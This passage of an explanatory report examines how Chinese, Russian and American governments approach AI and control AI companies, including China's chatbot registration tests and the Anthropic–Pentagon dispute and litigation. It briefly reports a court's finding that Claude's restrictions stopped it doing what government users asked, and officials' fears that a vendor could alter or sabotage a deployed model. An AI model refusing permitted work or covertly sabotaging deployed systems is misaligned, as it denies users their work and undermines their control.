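The plan's text gives more support to the other side. Its reference to AGI is half a sentence encouraging "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter aisafetychina (2026), notes that this wording implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one method, and that the Chinese term may just mean AI with many uses. The government's annual work report, published the same month, did not mention AGI, as Johanna Costigan observes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

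By contrast, the plan describes in detail "AI+", a programme to put AI to work across the economy and the state. It covers power grids, crop breeding, medical diagnosis, teaching and care for the elderly, and promises cheaper computing for small firms. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing favours broad use over an exclusive focus on frontier research. A commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), found the plan's tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on one index. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written before the plan was adopted, Arcesati expected it to combine self-reliance and wide use with "a lot of hype".

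The economist Martin Chorzempa found 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in its predecessor, while aisafetychina counted 30. AI has clearly become more important to Chinese planners, but the number of mentions does not show what they want it for.

China's leaders may be stressing wide use of AI because they do not yet have enough chips for an all-out race, not because they prefer it. Schaefer argues that American export controls have pushed China to get more out of the hardware it already has. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, adds that giving models away and competing on efficiency makes commercial sense when computing power is scarce. If the shortage is the reason, China's leaders would probably put a large share of any new supply of advanced chips into a few huge training projects, whereas officials who preferred wide use would spread the chips among hospitals, factories and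 local governments.

The published evidence suggests that China's present priority is wide use of AI, and that AGI is a longer-term interest. China could have a secret AGI project, since no government would describe one in a public plan. But if Chinese leaders believed, as Aschenbrenner does, that a short lead in superintelligence could decide the balance of power, it would be odd for them to tell thousands of officials to concentrate on wide use instead.

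### Putin and the "ruler of the world"

Vladimir Putin made the most famous statement about AI and power on 1 September 2017, when he said in a televised lesson for the start of the Russian school year that whoever became the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Three days later, Meyer (2017) noted in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that some outlets had exaggerated this into a Russian plan to take over the world.

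In the rest of the passage, however, Putin said that it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position" (Associated Press, 2017). He added that if Russia came to lead, it would share its technology with the rest of the world, as it was already doing with nuclear technology (GantNews). In the full passage, Putin both predicted what leadership in AI would bring and warned against letting anyone monopolize it.

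Putin's 2017 offer to share AI technology if Russia came to lead is poor evidence of good intentions too. Russia was not leading at the time, so the offer committed him to nothing. The nuclear comparison is also less generous than it sounds, because Russia sells reactors abroad and often supplies their fuel for years afterwards, which earns money and gives Russia some influence over the buyer.

In November 2023 Putin made his complaint about monopoly more specific, telling a Moscow conference that the West must not have a monopoly on AI and promising a more ambitious Russian strategy, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*. At the same annual conference on 26 November 2026, he repeated that the leaders in AI would be masters of the world and reminded listeners that he had said so ten years earlier, according to the Russian site Infox.ru's *The country that leads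 in AI will become master of the world* (2026).

Putin's proposals in 2026 were mostly about independence. Infox.ru's *Without AI technologies life will soon become impossible* (2026) reported him as saying that AI had to be "sovereign" because of the danger of models trained on other people's values. The state broadcaster RT, in *Putin* (2026), quoted him as saying that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. He also proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036, with priority for domestic models, according to Shilova's (2026) summary of the speech in the newspaper Izvestia. These statements support the first claim, that governments want control, and the concern about values suggests regime survival as a motive. Russia has just joined a Chinese-led AI organization and is in no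 position to become the world's only supplier.

### American dominance

The United States government uses more sweeping language than either of its rivals. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which Chorzempa quotes in DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan. "Unchallenged" means that no other country could compete, which goes beyond leadership. None of the five Chinese texts sets such a goal for China.

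Chorzempa nevertheless finds the two countries' plans strikingly similar. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, aim to speed up its development and use, and favour open-source models despite the safety risks. The American plan mentions the "geostrategic value" of open models that can rival China's. Anyone can use open models, so "dominance" here seems to mean a world that runs mostly on American technology. Chorzempa sees the main difference in the role of the state. In 2025 the US government wanted to remove regulations on AI companies at home, while the Chinese government planned to direct and fund much of the industry.

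The American plan openly sets conditions for other countries. It proposes exporting American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It also recommends pressure, including tariffs, on partners that sell rivals what American export controls forbid.

American officials continued to talk about leading in AI in 2026. "Lead the World in AI" is first on the White House website's list of top priorities. On 29 September President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026), and technology companies signed a voluntary accord with him on AI risks.

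Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2 October 2026). The refusal is hard to interpret. He might have wanted dominance and refused because shared safety rules would slow American companies down, or he might simply have distrusted Beijing and expected it to break the rules or use the talks to learn American methods. In either case, the refusal does not in itself deprive China of any AI. Xi, by contrast, called for common rules in July, although he had more to gain from them because China was in second place.

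### How much official silence proves

None of these texts from China, Russia or the United States states an aim of giving AI to a government's supporters at home and denying it to its opponents. The American plan comes closest in its foreign policy, which offers access to countries that join an alliance and threatens penalties for those that undermine export controls. Security explains much of this, since the penalties are for helping a rival get sensitive technology. But a country that could use American chips safely and preferred not to join the alliance would miss out on that access for political reasons.

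Chinese and Russian texts contain no similar statement, but this is weak evidence that those governments lack the motive, because a government that had it would rarely say so. If 30 out of 100 governments wanted to use AI to reward and punish, and one in ten of those would admit it in an official strategy, 27 of the 30 would stay silent, along with the other 70. An analyst who found no such statement in a government's strategy should then lower the estimated probability that it has the motive only from 30% to about 28%. If half of the 30 would admit it, the estimate would fall to about 18%.

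China's past conduct suggests that the lower rate of admission is more realistic. In 2017 the South Korean company Lotte provided land for an American missile-defence system, and Chinese authorities then closed dozens of its shops in China, citing fire safety. Everyone involved understood the closures as punishment, although there was no official policy of punishing the company. A threat works only if its target knows about it, but a government can deliver it privately or by making an example of someone.

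The same caution applies to promises of fairness. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not erode the uniqueness of other cultures, but Costigan doubts that Beijing would extend this principle to Taiwan, which is building its own language model partly to reduce its dependence on Chinese ones. The 5,000 training places will also test China's fairness. Eswatini belongs to the African Union and Paraguay to the Latin American group that Xi named, and both have long recognized Taiwan instead of Beijing. If China gives their citizens places on the same terms as citizens of neighbouring countries, that will be better evidence about its motives than the speech.

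## How the Chinese state controls its AI companies

The Chinese government owns only small stakes in the country's best-known AI developers, but it can stop any of them from releasing a model, taking foreign money or sending an engineer abroad. Most of these powers come from general rules that apply to companies regardless of their owners' politics. Officials have less often singled out one company or owner, but those cases are better evidence of whether Beijing rewards and punishes owners for their politics.

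### Permission to release a model

Since August 2023, companies have had to register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. The company tests the model and submits the results, and officials can run their own tests before they accept the registration. A 2024 technical standard sets the pass marks. The company compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those drawn for the test. The company also compiles at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on topics that include China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

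The search company Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, when the regulator cleared it along with several rivals. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services. Someone who loses access to one chatbot can try many others, unless officials tell every supplier to refuse that person. In October 2026, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a further registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

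The content rules continue to apply after release. China's regulations on "deep synthesis" (media that AI has generated or altered) require providers to keep to the "correct political direction", as quoted by Geopolitical Monitor. Because companies are responsible for whatever their products generate, managers have reason to censor more than the rules require. In October 2023, an essay disparaging Mao Zedong appeared on a children's learning tablet made by the AI company iFlytek. The company's shares fell 10% in a day, and its chairman announced that it had punished the staff responsible.

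The regulator also polices where companies send users' data. In September 2026 it was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had sent their users' questions to Anthropic's model Claude, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

### The Party inside the company

Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organizations, and the Party's constitution calls for one in any workplace with three or more Party members. In a private company, a party committee usually has no formal right to overrule the board. It organizes meetings and political study, and gives officials a contact who knows the business from inside.

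ByteDance, which created TikTok and makes the popular chatbot Doubao, set up its Communist Party committee in 2017. In April 2018 regulators shut down the company's joke-sharing app because they considered its content vulgar. The founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized for content that clashed with core socialist values. He promised to strengthen the Party's work in the company and to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The committee was already a year old, so losing the app probably did more to change his behaviour than the committee had. Zhang stepped down as chief executive and chairman in 2021, but ByteDance remained a private company.

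The state can also buy a small stake with special rights, often called a golden share. In April 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance has said the arrangement was a condition of its media licences in China. The other two directors can outvote the state's appointee, but the appointee still hears about plans early, and the others know that the regulator can withdraw a licence. In January 2023 a state-backed fund took a similar 1% stake in a subsidiary of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

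### Computing power and government customers

China's government is also a supplier and customer of its AI companies. The Cairo Review reports that the agency overseeing the largest state-owned firms presses them to expand their computing capacity and support open-source projects. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan adds government purchases of computing services and a national system that lets officials monitor computing power and direct its use. Such a system would give Beijing a convenient way to favour loyal developers if it wanted to, because refusing a company computing time attracts less attention than closing it.

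So far, the clearest interventions have favoured Chinese chips over foreign ones. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres could use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Demand for Nvidia's products continued despite these orders. The rising price of those products was one reason DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target in 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Details of DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Funding Revealed* (2026), which relays a report by the American technology publication The Information.

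Many government offices began using DeepSeek's models in early 2025. The Futian district of Shenzhen, for example, introduced 70 "AI employees" built on them to help with paperwork. But the models are open-weight, so an office with its own computers can run them without paying DeepSeek. Official adoption may therefore bring the company more prestige than revenue, and the government has less power to punish it by ending a contract.

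### Limits on investors and travel

Manus, a startup whose AI agent does tasks such as market research and coding, was subject to China's limits on both investment and travel. Its developer was a Chinese company that had moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced it was buying the business for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials opened a review on the grounds that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology (Fortune, 2026).

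In March 2026 China's state planning agency summoned Manus's two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In April China blocked Manus's $2 billion deal with Meta, although Meta maintained that it was legal. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced its separation from Meta on 11 August and warned that some users might lose data. By September Manus was operating independently again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

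The affair led to wider restrictions. The planning agency told several private companies, including Moonshot AI, to refuse American capital unless the government approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the startup StepFun was told the same and that regulators had decided on similar limits for ByteDance. New rules on overseas investment took effect on 1 June. They let officials review transfers of money, technology and staff, and even cover training courses held abroad, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026).

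China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state-owned firms. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also needed approval to go abroad. Wu wrote in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (*Ever Wider Controls*, 2026) that by late September officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short holidays. The government says it is concerned that technology could leak through these people or their relatives. Wu also mentions speculation that the real purpose is to stop whole families from fleeing.

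Border rules that took effect on 15 September gave officials a clearer legal basis for exit bans. Officials can now stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The internet regulator said the rules would not affect ordinary travellers.

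The travel limits depend on what people know rather than on their politics. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was among the entrepreneurs Xi Jinping invited to a prominent meeting in February 2025, yet his staff were among the first known to need permission to travel. This fits the security motive. The Manus founders did suffer for a decision Beijing disliked, but a government worried about losing technology would have blocked the sale however loyal they were. They also got their company back.

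### Who owns DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund and took no outside investment until 2026. It then held two very large funding rounds within months. The figures below come from Eastmoney, China Money Network's *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, which draws on company registration records from November.

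| | First round (completed June 2026) | Second round (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 50 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of the company | About 350 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion) |
| Share of the money from state investors | 2% | 27% |
| From the national AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| From the internet company Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
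| From the battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |

The second-round investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a single partnership. If state investors supplied 27% of the money in that round, they hold about 4.7% of the company through it, and state investments from the first round bring the total to roughly 5%. The largest state investors include China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, and the brokerage Citic Securities. The national AI fund's two investments give it a stake of only about 0.4%.

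Voting rights matter more than these percentages for control of DeepSeek. In the first funding round, every investor except the national AI fund had to put its money into an entity held by Liang, give up its voting rights and keep its shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. Liang also led the round, which preserved his control, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The exemption is a sign of the fund's special standing, but its stake of less than half a percent is too small to outvote him.

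DeepSeek itself favoured government and corporate money and turned away funds that pool private individuals' savings, so the jump from 2% to 27% is not necessarily the start of a takeover. Besides chip prices, it worried that an AI bubble might burst and make money harder to raise later. It is also considering a listing in Shanghai in 2027, which would need official approval, so it may have wanted state shareholders for their influence as well as their cash.

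The state could require a great deal of DeepSeek even without shares in it. The company has to register its models, censor them and get permission for American investment and some foreign travel. China's National Security Law also obliges it to cooperate on loosely defined security matters. Geopolitical Monitor points out that DeepSeek stores personal data in China under Chinese law, so officials could demand information about users abroad. This does not show that they have done so.

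Official pressure doesn't always work. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's. The attempts repeatedly failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

Governments have taken stakes in other developers too. During 2025, investment companies owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai put money into Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which later listed in Hong Kong. Chinese cities often invest like this to compete for promising firms and the jobs and taxes they bring, which fits the growth motive. The national AI fund began in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, and its two investments in DeepSeek used only about 3% of that.

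### The campaign against technology companies

The best precedent for punishing owners who defy the Party predates the AI boom. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing China's financial regulators of stifling innovation and its banks of thinking like pawnshops. Ten days later, the authorities halted a share sale that was about to raise more than $34 billion for Ant Group, his financial technology company. Ma largely disappeared from public view. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, equal to 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for abusing its market power.

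The ride-hailing company Didi had a similar experience. It listed in New York in June 2021, reportedly after the internet regulator urged it to wait. Within days the regulator announced a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. The company left the New York exchange, paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan in July 2022 and got its app back in stores in January 2023. Ma gave up control of Ant that same month.

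Both cases resemble the reward-and-punish pattern, but regulators also had other reasons to act. Ant had arranged an enormous volume of consumer loans while carrying little of the risk, which would worry any regulator, and Didi held sensitive data about people's movements. The campaign also hurt companies whose owners had kept quiet. Tencent's founder had made no speech like Ma's, yet in 2021 the government limited children to about three hours of online games a week. It also abolished most of the profitable tutoring industry for schoolchildren. Ma's speech seems to have affected the timing and severity of his treatment more than the decision to tighten regulation.

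Beijing changed course as growth slowed. At the February 2025 meeting that Liang attended, Ma sat in the front row and shook Xi's hand. A law promoting the private economy took effect that May and reaffirmed the importance of private firms to China's economy, but it did not prevent the restrictions on investment and travel that followed in 2026. Owners who remember 2020 may also avoid quarrels with the government without any new threat, which makes this kind of control hard for outsiders to observe.

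### Work for the military

The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military industry. It contrasts them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. There is more evidence of lighter involvement. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. That June, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese army and related organizations, and alleged that the company was willingly helping the army and intelligence services.

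The army can also use an open-weight model without the developer's help. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built an intelligence tool from Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published under terms that forbade military use. A mention of DeepSeek in an army contract is therefore weak evidence that the company took part. Proof that its engineers had adapted a model for the army would be much stronger evidence.

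Smaller, specialized firms may be closer to military operations. MizarVision, which uses AI to analyse satellite images and is 5.5% owned by the Chinese government, published labelled pictures of American bases in Saudi Arabia and on the island of Diego Garcia around the time of the 2026 war with Iran. Geopolitical Monitor notes that Iran attacked both places and that American intelligence officials reportedly think the pictures helped. It also considers it highly likely that MizarVision gave Iran other images privately, but infers this from the published ones. The government's 5.5% stake does not show that it ordered the company to publish the pictures or to supply Iran.

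### Steering or seizure

The Cairo Review argues against a takeover because it would damage the companies Beijing was trying to control. Leading developers depend on talented engineers, contact with foreign researchers, paying customers and freedom to experiment. A nationalized lab could have all the state's computers and still fall behind if its best people left or had to wait for officials to approve each idea. The article predicts that the state will build a "strategic exoskeleton" of computing, standards and contracts around private companies, and identifies the main risk as this becoming too burdensome for them to innovate.

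Others regard China's AI companies as already state-controlled in practice. Geopolitical Monitor argues that China's rules make the whole industry serve the Party, whereas the Trump administration could not force Anthropic to abandon its principles. No leading Chinese developer is known to have refused a military request as Anthropic did. They may always agree, the army may have asked for little, or refusals may stay private.

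The two sides largely agree that a Chinese company could not defy a direct order for long. They disagree about how much the companies otherwise decide for themselves, and here the evidence favours the Cairo Review. A company under close state direction would hardly have moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta, and Beijing took about eight months to undo the sale. Liang kept his voting rights, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia when Huawei's chips failed. The state seems better at stopping companies than at directing their research. But growing limits on investment and travel are leaving companies with fewer decisions they can make without asking.

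The Cairo Review identifies five conditions under which Beijing would consider harsher measures:

- A company or model becomes indispensable but resists official guidance, especially on military, security or social matters.
- AI contributes to a serious cyber attack, biological threat, outbreak of unrest or leak of politically sensitive information.
- A crisis over Taiwan, a military confrontation with the United States or new sanctions threaten China's computing power and models.
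- American or allied companies develop a dangerous new capability while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- Developers use foreign data centres, cloud services or capital in ways that Beijing cannot accept.

Even then, it expects Beijing to begin with tighter licensing, a stronger Party presence, compulsory government access to models and control over who gets computing power. Beijing would seize a company outright only if those steps failed or the company became both essential and unmanageable. All five conditions concern security or political control, and none requires the government to want AI as a reward for its supporters.

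The Manus sale nearly met the condition about foreign capital, and Beijing reversed the deal without taking over the company. Anthropic's Mythos partly tested the condition about American capabilities, which the Cairo Review considers perhaps the most important. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that concern about such models added to China's efforts to protect its own. In response, officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export limits and tougher penalties for technology theft, but did not take over any of the three companies.

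## How the United States government has treated its AI companies

After Anthropic publicly refused a request from the Pentagon, the American government bought from another company and also told every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. The order to contractors suggests that elected governments, and not only autocracies, want to control AI companies. The lawsuits that followed the refusal made government emails and memos public. Nobody has reported a leading Chinese AI developer refusing a request from its country's army, so outsiders can only guess how Beijing would respond.

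### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision.

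That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws did not address. In a public statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he supported lawful intelligence work abroad and pointed out that the company's Pentagon contracts had never included either use. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

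For the Pentagon, the dispute was about who makes military decisions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do, and he did not want suppliers adding more limits. The Pentagon also had a practical worry, since a commander cannot stop mid-operation to check a company's terms of use. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly objects to the uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

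Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, other agencies and their partners. Or he might force it to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put national defence orders first. The second threat contradicts the first, because it treats as essential a product that the first treats as too dangerous to use.

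Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade anyone doing business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban applied even to purchases unrelated to military work, such as a Claude subscription held by a company that sold boots to the army.

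In early March the Pentagon formally applied the label under two laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Anthropic could challenge one designation in an ordinary federal court in California but had to take the other directly to an appeals court in Washington. It sued in both courts on 9 March.

### The finding of retaliation

Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, that the company had no fair chance to respond beforehand, and that the label broke the law Hegseth had cited.

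To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by showing that it would have done the same if Anthropic had not spoken. This makes the case unusually good evidence about motive, because officials had to produce and defend their records.

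Lin relied heavily on timing and on the officials' own words. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the government recording a concern about supply chain risk. Hegseth first raised one after newspapers reported the quarrel, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement. Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying the label one business day after Hegseth announced it. In it, he counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Two days later he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

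The security argument also weakened during the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot view, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and then argued that its real concern was a future version that Anthropic might secretly sabotage. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, which left its lack of trust in the company as the only basis for the argument.

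Officials also kept working with Anthropic. In April senior White House staff discussed collaborating on Mythos, and journalists reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. The Pentagon is unlikely to have wanted the newest model from a company it suspected of sabotage.

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) notes that refusing to take part in something is not automatically speech, so a government that punishes a refusal does not necessarily violate the right to free speech. But it treats the attacks on Anthropic's "woke" politics and "sanctimonious rhetoric" as near admissions that officials also objected to the company's opinions. The government maintained that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this, partly because the private negotiations had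 stayed polite and were continuing when the public punishment began.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater". If Altman was right, the Pentagon accepted from a friendlier company much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding, which would be strong evidence of favouritism. If Amodei was right, OpenAI had given the Pentagon what it wanted, and the Pentagon could have preferred OpenAI for that reason rather than a political one.

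Even if Lin's findings are correct, the episode only partly matches the claim that governments want AI in order to reward and punish. The government withdrew its own business, and tried to make its contractors withdraw theirs, to punish a company that would not give up control over how its model was used, but it did not deprive an opponent of AI. The Pentagon's insistence on being allowed all lawful uses also does not show that it planned mass surveillance of Americans.

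### The appeals court and the dissent

On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned the second designation, made under a supply chain law that Congress passed in 2018, and the panel did not review Lin's decision. Anthropic had supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only brief supporting the government.

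Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

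Much of the case depended on the meaning of a few verbs in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to, among other things, "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that these words describe spies and saboteurs, not an American company with openly stated terms. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority disagreed. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow. Neither meaning requires bad intentions, so the majority considered what Anthropic did rather than why.

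Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Using the same methods of interpretation and the law's history in Congress, she concluded that the law was aimed at "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She also pointed out that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable would be certain to "manipulate" a product, and would therefore count as a supply chain risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

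At the hearing in May, both judges in the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI is. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". That is a reasonable worry about using any AI model in a war, but it applies equally to the rival models the Pentagon kept.

The two courts reached different results partly because the laws differ. The one Lin applied refers to sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 law refers to "any person". But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive, on much the same facts. The appeals court's explanation works best for the narrow question of whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. A dispute over a contract term could well lead a buyer to do that. It does not explain why the agency that regulates housing finance had to stop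 using Claude, or why military contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Most likely, the Pentagon had a genuine reason to drop Claude, and the President and Hegseth then added penalties because Anthropic had defied them in public.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

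### The order on foreign nationals

On Friday 12 June, while both lawsuits were under way, the government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, which the company already restricted, and Fable 5, the limited version it had released to the public that week. Anthropic took both models offline the same day. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the order as the government's most significant step until then to restrict access to advanced AI.

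The order was an export control, and the Commerce Department's general authority for such controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its regulations, the department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule or holding a hearing. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which would explain why the order was based on nationality rather than location. It is less clear whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2009 the department advised that renting out computing power did not. The order ended before any court could rule on the question.

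The order covered only foreigners, but Americans lost access too, most likely because Anthropic had no quick way to tell the two groups apart. An AI company may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship, and a business customer may have staff from dozens of countries. The order applied immediately, and checking passports would have taken weeks.

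Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that it did not specify the government's security concerns. The company accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set a clear and fair procedure. Officials reportedly feared that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, once it had reviewed those concerns.

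Security explains the order better than a wish to punish Anthropic a second time, even though it came less than four months after Trump's ban. The order covered two unusually capable models but not Anthropic's older ones, and the government lifted it even though Anthropic had not dropped its lawsuits or accepted the military uses it had refused. The order also treated a British hospital and a Chinese laboratory alike, whereas a government rewarding its friends would probably have exempted the citizens of close allies. But a careful security policy would also have made exceptions for allies, so the order looks hasty as well.

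The government also restrained OpenAI, a friendlier company, at about the same time. In late June, OpenAI delayed the wide release of its new model, GPT-5.6, after a request from the administration, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Altman had by then spent months proposing to officials that the government take a stake in the company. His goodwill did not prevent the delay, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

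### Requests, promises and orders

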